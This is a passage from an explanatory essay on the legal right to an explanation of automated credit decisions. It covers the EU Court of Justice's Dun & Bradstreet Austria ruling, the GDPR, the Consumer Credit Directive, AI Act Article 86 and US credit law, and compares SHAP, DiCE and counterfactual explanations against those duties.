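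The auditor also needs access to the right model. Wachter and colleagues point out that models change, so a lender would have to calculate the counterfactuals when it made each decision or keep a record of the model as it was then. Without such a record, an auditor who arrived a year later might examine a model that had never refused the applicant. Wachter and colleagues also propose interfaces through which individuals or outside auditors could request explanations directly, and leave open who should pay for them.

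## What the law asks for: an explanation or the algorithm

European courts have had to decide whether a company that scores people owes them its formula or only an explanation. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, considered a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

A phone company in Austria turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic it had used. The agency went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

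The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may still make such a decision in some cases, for example when a contract makes it necessary, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds on them and, if it makes automated decisions of this kind, get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

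It wasn't clear how much this covered. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how scholars have long disagreed over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation at all, since the word "explanation" appears only in its introductory text. It was also unclear who had made the decision, because the agency produced the score and the phone operator refused the contract. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had already held that a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

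In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It gave her no further information after the ruling, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, accepted that. CK then took the case to the Vienna administrative court, which noticed that the agency's information showed her to have very good credit standing, even though the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

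That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list included CK's data (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the other information. This comes close to full transparency, since CK could have recalculated her score.

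### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company must give this explanation even when its system is complicated.

The judges reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text has "meaningful", while the Dutch and Portuguese texts have words for "useful" and the Romanian text has one for "relevant". The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They also reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

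The ruling therefore combines two requirements, and an explanation can meet one without meeting the other. It must be faithful to what was "actually applied", and it must be "intelligible", which means using a readable domain. The weights of a large network would be faithful but not intelligible. "Equal weighting" is easy enough to read but, if the Vienna court was right about the facts, it didn't match what the agency had done. The Court of Justice held that in that case the agency would have to explain the difference between the two results.

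Some national courts had required less explanation than the Court of Justice. According to Górski, the Amsterdam court of appeal held that a company had to disclose only how much each factor counted across all cases. The Court of Justice described a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, which seems to require a local explanation of the individual decision as well as a global one.

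For credit scores, the Court added that the Vienna judges could accept information about how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is effectively a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't call it that. The Court seems to have had in mind something like the imaginary lender's letter, in which the lender tells the refused applicant that one missed payment instead of two would have been enough for approval.

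That letter alone, however, does not seem to describe the procedure and principles the lender applied, because the rival lender could send the same letter about a different model. The Court gave this only as an option for the Vienna judges, so a lender would be unwise to assume that one counterfactual is always enough. The lender would be safer if it also explained that it looks at income, missed payments and years at the address, and that a higher income can make up for missed payments.

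A counterfactual would probably have helped CK more in contesting the refusal than in changing her circumstances to pass. She couldn't change her date of birth, and she was unlikely to move house for a phone contract. But if the agency had told her that she would have passed at a different address, she would have known to object to the use of her address.

### Secrets go to an overseer

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general rule. A company that thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

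So the individual is entitled to a translation, and an overseer receives the fuller disclosure. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release, says that an algorithm alone is not an adequate explanation and that secrecy does not by itself justify withholding everything.

This arrangement is weaker than giving an auditor regular access. The overseer receives the material when the company claims the material needs protection, or when the authority uses its general power to demand information. If a company sends a readable but false explanation and never mentions trade secrets, perhaps nobody will check the explanation against the model. In CK's case the contradiction was hard to miss, because she had a very good score but no contract.

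The Court dealt separately with mistakes in the data. People can check their records through the ordinary right to see their own data, so the explanation only has to tell them which records to check.

Using these rights can take years. The Court ruled more than five years after CK won in Austria, and it only told the Vienna court how to interpret the law. The Vienna court still had to decide what the agency owed her.

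### Who may ask, for what, and from when

People also have a right to an explanation under two newer European laws, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (Article 18(8)) and the AI Act (Article 86), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. US law has a much older duty to give reasons.

| Law | Who may ask | What they may ask for | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | May 2018 |
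| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |
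| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Anyone refused credit | The specific reasons | The 1970s |

The directive's right to an explanation is the easiest of the European rights for a borrower to use. The borrower can ask for an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision, as long as automated processing played a part. But the directive covers only consumer credit. An ordinary monthly phone contract like CK's would probably fall outside it, which would leave her with the GDPR.

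The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but Article 86 covers the refused applicant only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that Article 86 is irrelevant to credit scoring because the directive already provides that right. This conclusion is probably correct for most loans, although the words "to the extent" leave room to argue that Article 86 covers anything the directive omits. Article 86 should matter more in a field such as recruitment, where software may rank the candidates before a manager chooses one. The GDPR covers such a decision only if the manager mostly follows the ranking.

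The starting date of Article 86 became more complicated in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new regulation didn't change its wording. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the AI Act's general starting date didn't change either. Formally, then, people have had the right since August 2026.

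It isn't obvious that anyone can use Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The omnibus also exempts systems already in use when those sections start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, the exemption would let a company introduce a recruitment system in November 2027 and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. The AI Act leaves rights under the GDPR in place, so the ruling in CK's case doesn't depend on any of these dates.

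The American duty is narrower but more definite. Lenders must give a refused applicant the specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. But the official commentary allows brief reasons, such as "length of residence", without an explanation of how they counted against the applicant. Such a reason would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice.

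The commentary also suggests that a lender can find the main reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just qualified. If the average applicant earns 3 thousand a month and has no missed payments, the first method makes missed payments the main reason for the imaginary lender's refusal. If people who only just qualify tend to resemble the approved neighbour, the second method makes income the only reason. The choice of reference point can therefore change the reasons given in a legal notice, just as it changes SHAP scores.

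### Do current methods meet these duties?

Researchers disagree about how well post-hoc methods satisfy these laws. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites a systematic review of the question by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, with the phrase "law-XAI translation gap" in its title.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) try to measure the gap. They took ten explanation methods that work with any model and scored each from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, which means that explanations change little between similar cases. A legal expert among them decided which properties each part of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, they concluded that an explanation must be short and stable, and must include the features that influenced the decision and no others. It must also, in their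 view, be fairly hard to manipulate, but they gave this half the weight of stability.

They divide each rating by 5 and average the results within three categories, then average the categories. DiCE, a method that generates several counterfactuals, gets 1 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness is therefore (1 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 / 5 = 0.4. Their ratings and formula give these scores for five of the methods:

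| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (conditions that keep the decision the same) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules chosen with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the rankings. But the ratings matter more than the weights. If DiCE had received 4 for stability instead of 1, it would have tied with SHAP at 0.80. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from the literature. ChatGPT suggested the first set, and the researchers changed every one.

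DiCE's low score is also debatable. It loses points because it may suggest a different change each time it runs. If one run shows that earning 3 thousand would have been enough and another shows that one missed payment would have been acceptable, both statements are true, and the applicant is better off with both. SHAP gets full marks for faithfulness, yet Bilodeau and colleagues found that its scores were close to useless for predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, which is roughly what the Court of Justice suggested telling CK. SHAP may be better for identifying what counted, but a counterfactual answers the Court's question more directly.

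Existing methods can arguably already supply most of what the law requires. Sovrano and colleagues recommend basing explanations on SHAP and similar methods, and adding counterfactuals or simple rules for readers who need something short. They leave the presentation to each organisation because they think the law requires an explanation that is reasonably clear to an average customer, not one tailored to each person. A lender that followed this advice would tell the applicant in plain words which facts counted and what would have changed the result. That looks close to what the Court described.

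Górski objects that explanation methods arose to help developers find faults, while consumers need knowledge they can act on, which the raw output of these methods doesn't provide. Górski cites studies in which lawyers saw passages a program had highlighted as important and weren't sure what to make of them. On this view, technical explanations alone are a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful.

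Górski wants lenders to give a justification instead: the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. Judges already work this way. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided. A bank that refuses credit because of a credit agency's score should likewise have to defend the refusal on its own account.

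Some of this is an objection to poor presentation. Górski's own examples of technical methods include one that would tell an applicant to cancel some credit cards, which a consumer can act on. A justification can also be plausible without being faithful, which the Court's wording guards against. The lender could write a well-argued letter about the applicant's low income when the model had refused them for something else. Górski suggests that language models could one day write justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate, but this could make the problem worse if nobody checks the justifications against the scoring model.

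But Górski is right that some of what people may need isn't in the model. European data protection guidelines, which Górski quotes, call for an account of why the categories of data are "considered pertinent". The lender can use SHAP to find that five years at an address added a point, or a counterfactual method to find that ten years would have led to approval. Neither method can establish that years at an address ought to count. For that, the lender would need evidence that people who stay longer at an address are more likely to repay. It would also need to justify the criterion to applicants who have to move often for work.
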